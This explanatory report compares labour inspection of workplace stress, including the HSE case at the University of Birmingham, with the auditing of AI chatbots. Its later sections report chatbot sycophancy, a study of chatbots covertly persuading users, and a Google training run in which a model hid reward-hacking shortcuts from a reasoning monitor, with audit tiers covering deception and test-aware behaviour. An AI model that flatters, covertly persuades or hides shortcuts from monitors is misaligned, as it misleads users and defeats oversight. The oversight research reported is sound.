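Both sets of benchmarks are relative. The scoring method made about a fifth of the 136 organisations red on each topic, and if every employer in Britain had overloaded its staff equally, the colours would not have shown it. The 136 had also chosen to run the survey, and a third of the data came through one company that sells a stress assessment system. A red score is therefore a poor basis for alleging a breach of the law. HSE tells employers to check all results with staff, for example in focus groups, and to treat comparisons on single questions only as a "prompt for discussion".

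Bullying is an exception. The spreadsheet shows in red the number of people who report being bullied at least sometimes, whatever the average, because many people HSE consulted thought any bullying was unacceptable.

In Sweden, Berthelsen and colleagues based their benchmarks on a random sample of employees, which avoids relying on organisations that volunteer. But only about 31 per cent of the people contacted replied. Women, older people and those with higher education replied most often, so the researchers weighted the answers to correct for this. Weighting cannot correct for differences between people in the same group who replied and those who did not, for instance if the most overloaded nurses had no time for a questionnaire.

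Women, public employees and white-collar workers each scored 15 to 19 points higher on emotional demands than their counterparts. A hospital will therefore tend to score worse than the national average but about the same as other hospitals. Comparing it with other hospitals is fairer to the employer, who cannot avoid having distressed patients, but it can also make a hazard look normal because the whole sector shares it.

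### Telling two workplaces apart

Benchmarks assume that a workplace's average reflects the workplace and not just the people who happened to answer. Statisticians check this with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of all the variation in answers that lies between workplaces. If everyone within a workplace gave the same answer and workplaces differed, the ICC would be 1. If workplaces differed no more than random groups of people, it would be 0. The reliability of an average from m respondents is then:

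reliability = m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

Berthelsen and colleagues use this kind of reliability under the name ICC(2), and call values below 0.5 poor and values above 0.75 good.

The Norwegian survey shows how much the result depends on the topic. At the start, 1,669 home care workers in 96 municipalities answered, an average of about 17 per municipality. The table applies the formula to the ICCs that Finnanger Garshol and colleagues report.

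| Topic | ICC | Reliability with 17 respondents | Respondents needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 0.104 | 0.66 | 26 |
| Empowering leadership | 0.053 | 0.49 | 54 |
| Role clarity | 0.006 | 0.09 | 497 |
| Bullying by a superior | 0.001 | 0.02 | about 3,000 |

For workload, the calculation is (17 × 0.104) / (1 + 16 × 0.104) = 1.768 / 2.664 = 0.66. The municipalities' true averages differ by about 0.25 points on the five-point scale, while chance variation in who answers shifts a 17-person average by about 0.17. An inspector could use such scores to draw up a rough list of the municipalities with the heaviest workloads. For role clarity, the true differences are only about 0.05 points and the chance variation is three times as large, so a ranking would mostly reflect luck. More respondents would not help, because the municipalities in the survey employed only 20 to 100 care workers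 each.

These ICCs describe variation between municipalities, which in this survey is close to variation between workplaces because each municipality has one small home care service. But a service may have more than one unit, and the municipal average would hide an overloaded unit next to a comfortable one. The ICCs also come from statistical models that adjust for earlier answers and working hours, so the values for the raw scores may differ. All the respondents did the same kind of work, and a comparison of care services with banks and warehouses would probably find larger differences.

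Questions can be good even when their ICC is low. Average role clarity was about 4.3 out of 5, so most care workers everywhere knew what their job required, and there was little difference to rank. Bullying, however, can ruin one person's working life without changing the average for the other 16, so an inspector has to look for individual cases, as HSE does with its red warning.

Small groups create a further conflict between detail and privacy. HSE's spreadsheet does not show results for groups of fewer than ten people, but whoever runs the survey can still open the sheet with everybody's raw answers, and HSE only recommends discretion. A worker in a team of eight who knows this may well answer cautiously.

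### Why inspectors need other evidence

The ILO recommends combining surveys with personnel records and other data from the organisation. Each source makes up for a weakness in another. In a call centre, the telephone system records how many calls each operator took and how long callers waited, so an inspector can check a complaint about workload without relying on anyone's memory. Those records do not show whether a supervisor humiliates people who fall behind. Interviews can reveal this, and can also explain why a survey score is low.

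Sickness absence is harder to interpret because it is an outcome that may appear months after the exposure began, and people fall ill for many reasons unrelated to work. Absence can even fall while conditions get worse, if workers come in sick because they fear for their jobs. Staff turnover can hide harm from a survey, because those who suffered most may already have left. Documents such as rosters and minutes show what management knew and planned. They are often the best evidence that an employer ignored a problem, but weak evidence that a protective measure worked.

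Self-reports are more reliable than employers sometimes suggest. The ILO cites research that compared them with job-exposure matrices, which assign every occupation a typical level of exposure, and found similar results. A matrix avoids the bias of individual answers, but it would give every call centre in the country the same score, so it is of little use to an inspector choosing between two of them.

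### How the ILO arrived at 840,000 deaths a year

Workplace surveys can show exposure, but nobody can count the deaths that result from it. When a 58-year-old lorry driver dies of a heart attack, no test can determine whether long hours caused it. Epidemiologists therefore estimate an attributable fraction, the share of cases of a disease that would not have occurred without the exposure. Niedhammer, Sultan-Taïeb and colleagues (2021), in *Update of the fractions of cardiovascular diseases and mental disorders*, give the usual formula:

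AF = P × (RR − 1) / (1 + P × (RR − 1))

P is the proportion of people exposed, and RR is the relative risk, which is the risk of illness among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. For example, about 26 per cent of European employees had job strain in 2015, meaning high demands with little control over their work. Earlier studies found that people with job strain were 1.77 times as likely to develop depression. P × (RR − 1) is 0.26 × 0.77, or 0.20, and 0.20 divided by 1.20 gives 0.17. On these figures, job strain accounts for 17 per cent of depression among European employees.

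The ILO estimate covers five exposures: job strain, high effort for low reward, job insecurity, working 55 hours or more a week, and bullying. The ILO estimated how common each is, combined this with relative risks from earlier reviews, and applied the resulting fractions to worldwide deaths. The result was 840,088 deaths a year, of which 783,695 were from heart disease and stroke and 56,393 from depression. Depression accounts for 7 per cent of these deaths but more than half of the almost 45 million years of healthy life that the ILO estimates people lose to these exposures each year, because it disables many more people than it kills.

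UN News' *Long hours, stress and harassment* (2026) describes these conditions as "causing" hundreds of thousands of early deaths. The calculation cannot prove this because it assumes that the exposures cause the diseases. Niedhammer and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and consider it justified where the evidence is strong. The evidence is stronger for some pairs of exposure and disease than for others. In their review, job strain had no significant link with stroke overall, and the figure for bullying and depression came from studies that had adjusted little for other differences between people.

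The measure of exposure also affects the result. Niedhammer and colleagues counted employees as having job strain if they were above the whole sample's median for demands and below its median for control. Half the sample is above each median, so if demands and control were unrelated, a quarter of employees would have job strain whatever their actual conditions. The observed 26 per cent is very close to that. This method allows a comparison between Greece, with 47 per cent, and Norway, with 13, but the 26 per cent is not an independent count of Europeans whose work is dangerous.

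People also often have more than one of these exposures. An insecure job may be badly paid and come with a bullying manager, so adding up the separate fractions would count some cases twice. Niedhammer and colleagues therefore gave a range. The exposures together account for 17 per cent of depression if they overlap completely and 35 per cent if they do not overlap at all.

The worldwide estimate requires more extrapolation. The ILO states that surveys of working conditions are rare in low- and middle-income countries, yet its table attributes exactly 174,311 deaths in Africa to these exposures. The true worldwide number could also be higher, because the estimate leaves out most psychosocial hazards and all diseases except heart disease, stroke and depression.

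The estimate gives inspectorates a good reason to pay attention to psychosocial hazards, but it cannot help them choose which workplaces to visit or show that a visit would save anyone. Even a perfect inspectorate could not prevent all 840,000 deaths, because the formula compares the present with a world in which nobody has an insecure job or works 55 hours a week.

### Reliance, flattery and persuasion by chatbots

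Chatbots can also do harm that is small for most users and leaves no obvious trace. A lonely user may come to rely on a chatbot for company and see friends less. A chatbot may be sycophantic, agreeing with users or flattering them even when they are wrong. It may also gradually steer what people believe. Users rarely report such harm because someone a chatbot has flattered or persuaded usually does not feel harmed.

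*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week experiment on emotional reliance in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or to one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so the experiment cannot show whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people use chatbots more.

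In a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues used software to look for signs of emotion in more than three million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. An average over all users would hide these users, just as a municipality's average hides a bullied care worker.

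In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured sycophancy by comparing the replies of 11 models with those of humans. The models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. Overloaded workers tend to complain about overload, but users may rate a sycophantic chatbot highly, so an audit that relies on asking them could miss the harm.

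Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) made the most careful measurement of gradual persuasion so far in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters in three American states, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

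Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which the researchers translate into about 1 percentage point in a hypothetical vote. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks had detected no effect.

Low exposure helps explain the difference. According to the service's logs, only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income after five weeks. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, but only 60 per cent had encountered the topic by the end. A company could make its chatbot raise a topic more often, but users might notice, as they did in May 2025 when the chatbot Grok brought up claims about South Africa in conversations about baseball.

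Lack of exposure cannot be the whole explanation. If the hidden instructions affected only the 60 per cent who encountered the topic, the effect on them was about 0.034 / 0.60, or 0.057 standard deviations, still a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. The instructions limited the chatbot to at most one passing remark per conversation, which probably persuades less than a discussion.

These results are reassuring about this method, but they cover one topic that gets little political attention, over two months, with people who were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week. An effect of 1 point could also decide a close election if it reached the whole electorate, although the margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on votes may have been zero.

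### Usage logs and surveys

Velez and colleagues needed logs to measure exposure and surveys to measure the outcome. The logs showed that 40 per cent of the group had never encountered the topic. Users could hardly have reported this themselves, because the chatbot was meant to avoid notice. The logs also showed how often the chatbot argued its case, but the surveys were needed to find out whether anyone changed their mind.

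| | Usage logs | Surveys of users |
|---|---|---|
| What they measure best | Time spent, topics, the chatbot's replies | Loneliness, trust, opinions |
| Who controls access | The provider or deployer | Anyone who can reach users |
| Typical error | Misreading what a conversation meant to the user | Poor recall, and too few replies |
| Main risk to users | Loss of privacy | Small, if answers stay anonymous |

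Even a complete usage log may not show why someone uses a chatbot. A person who spends three hours a day with one may be dependent on it, or may use it to write software at work. A short survey of a sample of users can distinguish these cases, provided the auditor can match answers to logs without learning who the users are. Chatbot users are harder to survey than employees, because an employer has a list of staff. The Swedish researchers got replies from 77 per cent of employees when they surveyed whole workplaces, compared with about 31 per cent of people in the general population. The response rate among chatbot users will probably be closer to the lower figure.

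An outside auditor would have found the effect of the hidden instructions very hard to detect from either source alone. Velez and colleagues knew which topic to look for and had a control group, but with 2,566 people in the final survey, the effect was barely distinguishable from chance. They would have needed roughly twice as many people to detect an effect of that size reliably. Reading the chatbot's instructions would have revealed the hazard in minutes. This works less well if a company trains the bias into a model, because there is then no instruction to read.

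### When a bad measurement carries a penalty

Some employers pay teams a bonus for each month without a reported injury. The bonus may make people more careful, but it also gives a worker with a sprained wrist a reason to say nothing, especially if colleagues would lose money too. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012) that 22 per cent of American manufacturers rewarded low rates of reported injuries. It found little research on whether such schemes reduce reporting, though several experts believed they could. The effect is hard to study because unreported injuries are missing from the records researchers would normally use.

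Questionnaires have the same weakness. A manager whose bonus depended on the HSE colours could hold the survey in a quiet month, or move the unhappiest people to another department first. HSE advises employers to use the results mainly to plan what to do next rather than to judge what they have done. This keeps the incentive to cheat low, but it also means that a bad score has few consequences, unlike in Chile.

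AI developers have met the problem in training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors check it for signs of misconduct, such as a shortcut that satisfies a test without doing the task. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, which a monitor that read only the reasoning would have recorded as a great improvement. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

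Google could discover this only because it could detect shortcuts without relying on the model's own reports. Labour inspectors can likewise compare an employer's injury log with hospital or insurance records, which the employer does not write and which do not affect bonuses.

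## What happens during an inspection

In a psychosocial inspection, the inspector usually starts from the employer's risk assessment and compares it with records and with what managers and workers say. Procedures differ between countries. The nearest thing to a common European text is the non-binding *Labour inspectors' guide for assessing the quality of risk assessments* (2018) from the Senior Labour Inspectors' Committee (SLIC), an EU body of representatives from the national inspectorates. A working group from seven countries wrote it, partly to make inspectors more confident in judging how employers handle these hazards.

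### Before the visit

The inspector first decides on the aims and topics of the visit and estimates its length. SLIC warns that psychosocial inspections usually take longer than others. The inspector also reads reports of earlier visits and learns which hazards are typical of the industry, such as theft and threats in shops or emotional demands and night work in hospitals.

Convention 81 allows inspectors to arrive unannounced, but SLIC sees an advantage in giving notice where national procedure permits it, because the visit then goes faster and more openly. The inspector tells the employer which workers they want to meet, which documents to have ready and which to send ahead. Notice undermines a psychosocial inspection less than an inspection of machinery, because an employer can refit a missing guard in a minute but cannot easily change two years of sickness records or what 200 employees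 remember. The employer can still write a risk assessment the week before the visit, so the inspector should ask when each document was written and who has used it since.

An inspection prompted by a complaint needs more preparation. According to the ILO training module *Inspection actions to deal with psychosocial risks*, people seldom complain about psychosocial hazards as such. They report exhaustion, overload or a bad atmosphere, and the inspector has to recognise the underlying hazard. If someone alleges harassment, the inspector interviews that person before contacting the employer, asking what happened, who was involved, what evidence exists and what the complainant hopes to achieve. The inspector then considers whether the alleged facts would legally amount to harassment.

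### At the workplace

SLIC recommends an opening meeting, a visit to the workplace and a closing meeting. At the opening meeting, the inspector goes through the risk assessment using a list of eleven questions. These cover who took part, which method the employer used, which groups of workers and areas of activity the assessment included, what hazards it found and what the employer did about them. The last question is whether anyone has checked that the measures worked. A longer checklist, for use with both the employer and the workers' representatives, allows the answers "yes", "to some extent" and "no" to most questions and ends with the inspector's verdict.

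SLIC advises inspectors not to accept a job satisfaction survey from an employer as a risk assessment, because it measures attitudes and motivation. The ILO regards even a questionnaire about hazards as only a first step. It also rejects assessments that treat all jobs alike, except in very simple companies, because different groups of workers face different hazards.

If the assessment and the measures look satisfactory, a short tour may be enough. If not, the inspector talks to people at several levels, from managers to workers, to find out whether the assessment covers the actual hazards. This approach saves time but favours employers who write well. An inspector can reduce that advantage by talking to a few workers at every visit, however good the documents look.

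Danish inspectors use a separate interview guide for each type of hazard, such as heavy workload, contradictory demands or bullying. According to EU-OSHA's *How labour inspectors address workforce diversity and psychosocial risks across Europe*, each guide covers how common the problem is, what the company does about it and what its consequences are. Inspectors may skip questions, but they must ask for evidence besides the interviews, such as company policies.

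Inspectors also interview workers in groups. Colleagues can correct one another and show that a problem affects the whole team, and the employer cannot easily trace a remark to one person. But a worker whose bully is in the group will probably say nothing, so inspectors need individual interviews as well.

An inspector walking through an office can see some forms of harassment, but not overload. The ILO module gives two examples: a complainant who has no work to do, and one who sits apart from colleagues for no logical reason. If the employer replies that the person did have tasks or training, the inspector can ask for records of them. Medical records help establish how much harm the person suffered, but they are weaker evidence of what happened because the doctor usually relies on the patient's account.

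At the closing meeting, the inspector tells the employer about the findings and any orders or recommendations. An employer with no risk assessment has to make one, and an employer whose assessment omits psychosocial hazards has to extend it. If the employer found a hazard and did nothing, or chose a measure that did not work, the inspector demands a better measure. SLIC notes that inspectors rarely order work to stop because of psychosocial hazards. Under national procedures, the inspector then decides whether to return to check that the employer has carried out its plan.

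### Why inspectors judge the employer's assessment

SLIC states that finding and assessing psychosocial hazards is the employer's job. The inspector judges whether the assessment is lawful, complete and adequate, and leaves the health of individual workers to doctors and psychologists. Norwegian inspectors apply the same principle to harassment. According to the ILO, they order the employer to investigate, while French and Spanish inspectors have guidelines for conducting their own enquiries.

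The employer writes the assessment and the inspector judges it, partly for practical reasons. If the inspector wrote it, the employer could blame the inspector for anything missing, and the inspector would be judging their own work at the next visit. Judging an assessment also takes less evidence than writing one. For example, if two nurses describe a night shift that is missing from the assessment, the inspector knows it is incomplete.

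Countries differ in how far their inspectors test the employer's written risk assessment. *The Role of Labour Inspectorates in Tackling the Psychosocial Risks at Work* (Toukas, Delichas and colleagues, 2015) describes two styles. In Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, inspectors analyse working conditions themselves to check whether the assessment is valid. In Austria, Britain, France, Greece, Italy and Spain, they concentrate on how the employer manages the risks and what measures are in place, and use the assessment mainly for an overview. The division is rough, and British inspectors have since criticised the content of at least one employer's assessment in detail.

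*Informer ou prescrire ?*, a French-language study, combined a survey of labour inspectors with interviews and observation of their work. It found that inspectors mostly encouraged employers rather than giving orders, and that they asked for general procedures but seldom examined the content and organisation of the work. An employer inspected in this way may introduce a new policy but leave the work itself, including the rota, unchanged.

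In September 2026 the Dutch inspectorate acknowledged that Eindhoven University of Technology had taken major steps on workload and inappropriate behaviour. It still issued a warning on four points, partly because the university had not sufficiently identified the underlying causes (Cursor, *TU/e receives warning from Labor Inspectorate*, 2026).

### What hinders inspectors

Many inspectors have had too little training. In 2012, inspectorates from 27 countries took part in a European campaign on psychosocial hazards. Toukas and colleagues report that three-quarters of inspectors had the necessary skills in only four countries. The share was about a quarter in fifteen countries, and five said they had no qualified inspectors. These figures are old, and training alone may not solve the problem. Denmark trains its inspectors to deal with harassment and other offensive behaviour, yet an evaluation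 cited by EU-OSHA found that they sometimes felt ill-equipped to advise on it, even when the company was willing to act.

Vague standards are another obstacle. Toukas and colleagues, who work for the Greek labour ministry, complain that European law and the agreements between employers and unions require employers to prevent stress without specifying how to assess it. An inspector can compare a noise reading with a legal limit, but there is no such limit for contradictory instructions. This may explain why so many inspectors ask for procedures.

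Inspectors also struggle to reach workers. *Informer ou prescrire ?* lists the difficulty of involving employees among the main constraints, along with the inspector's relationship with the employer. Reaching workers is harder in large firms. After unions warned about suicides at France Telecom, inspectors investigated for six months. According to the ILO, their main difficulty was collecting testimony from a workforce of more than 150,000 spread across the country.

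### The University of Birmingham

The local branch of the University and College Union (UCU) first raised concerns about workloads at the University of Birmingham in July 2022, according to *From guidance to enforcement*, a law firm analysis by Murray and Highfield. The university's own policy made each head of college responsible for a stress risk assessment. In February 2024 the branch wrote to all the heads, and none could produce an assessment, according to the branch's own account, *Health and Safety Executive (HSE) inspection* (2024). The branch complained to HSE that April.

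HSE began by writing to the university, which replied that it tracked why employees used its assistance programme and ran a staff survey. In December 2024 the inspector answered that "almost all your stated control measures are tertiary, or lagging measures", meaning they dealt with stress only once it had become a problem. The inspector saw no point in further correspondence and announced an inspection.

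The visits took place in September 2025. Foot Anstey's *HSE cracks down on mental health failures*, another law firm's account, reports that inspectors met senior leaders, including the vice-chancellor and the head of human resources, held 24 focus groups over four days, and reviewed the university's stress policies, risk assessments and sickness data. The unions' account, Birmingham UCU's *HSE inspection* (2025), says that many staff told the inspectors they did not know of any stress policy or risk assessment, and that academics described the formulas for sharing out their work as divorced from reality. Some of the groups were made up of union members, so they may have overrepresented the most dissatisfied staff. This matters less than it would in a survey estimating how many people were overloaded, because the inspectors were checking whether the university's arrangements worked.

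On 11 December 2025 HSE sent the university a letter identifying breaches of the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999. The letter was a notification of contravention, which is less serious than an improvement notice. The table draws on Murray and Highfield and on the union's summary, Birmingham UCU's *HSE Confirms Material Breaches at U. of Birmingham Following Union Safety Concerns* (2025).

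| What the university had | What HSE found |
|---|---|
| A stress policy | Colleges and schools had not completed their stress risk assessments |
| A stress risk assessment for the whole organisation | It was "too generic", identified no high-risk areas, and staff had no part in it |
| Guidance on working hours | Academics routinely worked in the evenings and at weekends |
| A model for allocating academic work | Departments used it inconsistently, and nobody monitored whether it worked |

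Inspectors could have discovered that the college assessments were missing just by asking for them. They needed to hear from staff, or see records of when people actually worked, to learn that academics worked at weekends, because a policy document was unlikely to show this.

The university had concluded that stress was not a significant issue, based on figures for sickness absence, use of the assistance programme and referrals to occupational health. According to Times Higher Education's *Birmingham reprimanded over management of work-related stress* (2025), HSE objected that the university had looked at these figures without considering other evidence, such as reports of stress-related incidents. The university replied that HSE had used its lowest level of intervention and had recognised that absence rates, including for stress, were below sector and national averages.

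The union, by contrast, had counted 17,525 days of stress-related absence since 2020. Both figures may be right, since a total over several years at a large employer can be high even when the rate is low. A low rate may also mean that people are coming to work ill.

HSE wrote that the university "cannot demonstrate sufficient understanding of the risk" to its staff. Its inspectors therefore did not have to decide which figure was more informative, or prove that workloads were excessive or had made anyone ill.

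HSE gave the university until 28 January 2026 to submit an action plan and until 30 September to complete it. The university had to review its policy and its general assessment, make assessments for each college, set up monitoring and consult staff throughout. Birmingham UCU objected in *Fragmented, Reactive, and Missing the Root cause* (2026) that the draft plan did not define success or address excessive workload as the cause of stress. The university did agree to draw up workload principles with the unions, including protected research time for academics.

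None of the steps HSE required sets a maximum workload, so the university could take them all while academics kept working weekends, though the duty to monitor would make this harder to overlook. Neither HSE nor the university appears to have published the outcome since the deadline passed.

### The same steps in an AI audit

An auditor might examine a companion chatbot because its users may come to depend on it. Like a labour inspector, the auditor could start with the provider's risk assessment and monitoring plan, and check which users they cover and what the provider did about the hazards it found. Minutes and release records would show whether anyone had objected to a feature that prolongs conversations. Staff might reveal in interviews that the safety review took place after the company had announced the launch date.

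The auditor would then examine the system. Usage logs show how many people spend several hours a day with the chatbot. The auditor can also query it directly, for example by writing as a user who wants to cancel dinner with a friend and counting how often the replies encourage this. The auditor can repeat a conversation a thousand times and change a single detail, whereas a labour inspector cannot rerun a night shift with one more nurse. Access to the system's internals may also help the auditor tell whether a bias comes from the provider's instructions or from training.

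How much of this an auditor can do depends on their access to the system. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some information about how the system works inside, and white-box access lets the auditor examine all of its internals, including the numerical weights the model learned in training.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes how to match auditors' access to the confidence an audit can give. It deals with "frontier" systems, meaning general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available. Independent auditors, mostly from private organisations, would use confidential information to check developers' claims about safety and security. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI. Of these, emergent social phenomena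 are the closest to psychosocial hazards.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An auditor may test the public chatbot while the company supplies one customer with a version that has weaker safeguards, or the company may change the chatbot's instructions the day after the test. Similarly, a labour inspector who interviews only the day shift can miss hazards on the night shift.

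### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What the auditor may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
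| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of logs, records of decisions, interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, authority to examine anything, continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, several independent teams, short-notice inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has foreseen |

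At level 1, an auditor relies heavily on what the company says. At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence they gather directly, and can repeat some of the company's tests. Audits aim to catch a company that sets out to deceive only at levels 3 and 4. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 1 was already achievable, level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year, and levels 3 and 4 would take until 2027 at the earliest, even with heavy investment.

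The Birmingham inspection most resembles level 2, because the inspectors compared the university's policies with its practice but did not monitor the university continuously. Yet labour inspectors have some powers that the proposal reserves for higher levels. They can question any employee in private, which an AI auditor could count on only from level 3, and they can arrive without notice, which the proposal provides for only at level 4. A statute grants inspectors both powers, and neither depends on new technology, but a private auditor has to negotiate them with the company.

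A company that has agreed to an audit may still withhold evidence. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors, like financial auditors, to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. HSE used similar reasoning at Birmingham when it counted the university's lack of information against the university. An AI auditor can apply this rule at any level of access, provided the law or the contract requires the company to show that it understands its risks.

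Brundage and colleagues also propose secure test environments where auditors can work without leaking the company's secrets and the company cannot watch the tests. A company that could watch might prepare its system for those particular questions, much as an employer who sits in on interviews can coach the next worker.

Follow-up has to be faster than in labour inspection. At Birmingham, 20 months passed between the complaint and the finding. A chatbot's provider might well replace the model in that time. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and monitoring the system's behaviour continuously. An audit's conclusions would lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer held.

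### What needs a direct test

In a process check, inspectors can find, without querying the system, that the provider never ran the tests in its own plan, or that complaints about dependence went to an inbox nobody read. As at Birmingham, they judge the firm partly against its own policy. A process check can also help explain faults that a test only detects. If a chatbot flatters its users, for example, the records may show that the provider trained it to earn high ratings from them.

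A provider can follow its procedures perfectly and still have planned the wrong tests. Somebody has to query the chatbot to find out whether it endorses a user's bad decisions, and combine logs with surveys to find out whether heavy users withdraw from their friends. The auditor also needs technical evidence that the version under test is the one the public uses, which Brundage and colleagues include from level 2 upward. Even a direct test can mislead if the system behaves differently when tested.

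At level 2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests to see whether they get the same results. If the results match, the auditor has some reason to trust the remaining tests. If they differ, the auditor should examine more of them. Repeating a test cannot reveal that the company chose an easy one, so auditors also need to add their own tests. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria.

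### Who could play the workers' part

The staff at Birmingham could tell inspectors whether managers followed the policy and, because they did the work, what the workload was like. In AI, different people usually have these two kinds of knowledge.

The provider's employees know how the company makes decisions. An engineer can say whether the safety team had time to finish its tests, but has probably never relied on the chatbot for companionship, as some users do. Engineers may also fear for their jobs, so private interviews and the choice of whom to interview matter as much as in a labour inspection. Under SLIC's procedure, the inspector names the workers to be interviewed. At level 1 of the AI proposal, the company supplies a list of key staff, and an auditor who relies only on that list may never meet an engineer who objected to a decision. For the highest levels, Brundage and colleagues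 add protected channels for whistleblowers and rewards for disclosures.

The deployer's employees see the system in use. At the supermarket chain that uses a program to rank job applicants, a recruiter knows whether managers ever read low-ranked applications, which the software company cannot learn from its own tests. These employees are the easiest group to interview in the traditional way because they share an employer and an inspector can find them at work.

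Users and other affected people know the system's effects best but are the hardest to reach. An auditor could draw a sample from the logs and have an independent intermediary contact those who agree to talk, so that the provider does not learn who took part. The sample should include people who have stopped using the chatbot, since some may have left because it harmed them. The auditor would need to check participants' accounts against the logs, since users whom the chatbot flatters seldom complain. Rejected job applicants can help only if they know that a program ranked them.

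Inspectors can also question a chatbot about itself in private, without the fear of dismissal that a worker might have. Because the provider trained the chatbot, inspectors need to test its answers like its other output rather than treat them as independent testimony.

Individual users also have no equivalent of the union that made the Birmingham case possible. The union kept up its complaint for more than three years, asked each college for the missing assessment and collected evidence for the inspectors. British union safety representatives have their own right to inspect workplaces, and the TUC, the national federation of unions, encourages them to use it to check for stress. AI law could give consumer groups or patients' associations a comparable right to see a provider's risk assessment and to put forward people for the auditor to interview.

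## Choosing where to inspect with few inspectors

HSE's inspectors could not visit any other employer while they were running focus groups at Birmingham. Every labour inspectorate makes this trade-off, and in some countries the average workplace would wait longer than a working lifetime for an inspection.

### How many inspectors there are

The United States has 1,651 workplace safety inspectors for 12 million workplaces and 155 million workers, according to a report by the union federation AFL-CIO, summarised in EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*. Of the inspectors, 618 work for the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the rest for state agencies. In 1991 there were 1,953 inspectors for 6.5 million workplaces, so the number of workplaces has nearly doubled while the number of inspectors has fallen by 15 per cent.

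Britain's HSE employed the equivalent of 899 full-time inspectors in October 2025, of whom 666 carried out its planned inspections and investigations (Department for Work and Pensions, *Health and Safety Executive*, 2025). The department gave an average of 967 for 2020/21. Britain has about 33 million people in work, so there is about one HSE inspector for every 37,000 workers, although local authorities inspect many shops and offices.

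Portugal had 448 inspectors for an employed population of 4.8 million in August 2024, up from 303 inspectors in 2018, according to EU-OSHA's *Supporting occupational safety and health compliance*.

| | Inspectors | Workers per inspector |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | 1,651 | 93,877 |
| Britain, October 2025 | 899 | about 37,000 |
| Portugal, August 2024 | 448 | about 10,700 |
| ILO benchmark of 2006 for industrial market economies | | 10,000 |

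The benchmark comes from ILO's *Strategies and practice for labour inspection* (2006), which allowed up to 40,000 workers per inspector in the least developed countries. Convention 81 requires only a "sufficient number" of inspectors, which the ILO acknowledged had no official definition. ILO's *Guidelines on general principles of labour inspection* (2023) later rejected the ratio, stating that one based only on the number of workers "should not be used as a benchmark" because it ignores workplace size, the complexity of the law and inspectors' other duties. ILO's *Effective enforcement of labour standards* (2026) repeats the point.

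Portugal shows why the ILO changed its mind. Portuguese inspectors also enforce the law on employment contracts and other labour relations, whereas OSHA and HSE deal with health and safety. The figure for Portugal therefore overstates the attention its inspectors give to safety.

Kathayat, Mohd Tohir and colleagues still see some use in ratios. In *OSH inspector ratio to strengthen decent workplace safety and health* (2026), they compare inspector numbers with injury rates across 85 countries and regions, and suggest 0.87 to 1.5 inspectors per 10,000 workers for high-income countries. But countries also differ in their industries and in how fully they record injuries, so the comparison cannot show that hiring more inspectors would make any of them safer.

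### The time between visits

How often an inspector comes depends on the number of workplaces and on how many visits each inspector makes:

years between visits = workplaces / (inspectors × visits per inspector per year)

If each of the 1,651 American inspectors visited 50 workplaces a year, they would take about 145 years to visit all 12 million workplaces once. Doing so in ten years at the same pace would take 24,000 inspectors. The AFL-CIO's estimate for federal OSHA alone is 191 years, up from 84 years in 1991.

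Other countries do much better. The table applies the formula to figures that Kathayat and colleagues took from ILO statistics.

| Country | Workplaces | Visits a year | Visits per inspector | Years between visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 260,659 | 49,253 | 156 | 5 |
| Finland | 226,491 | 22,500 | 65 | 10 |
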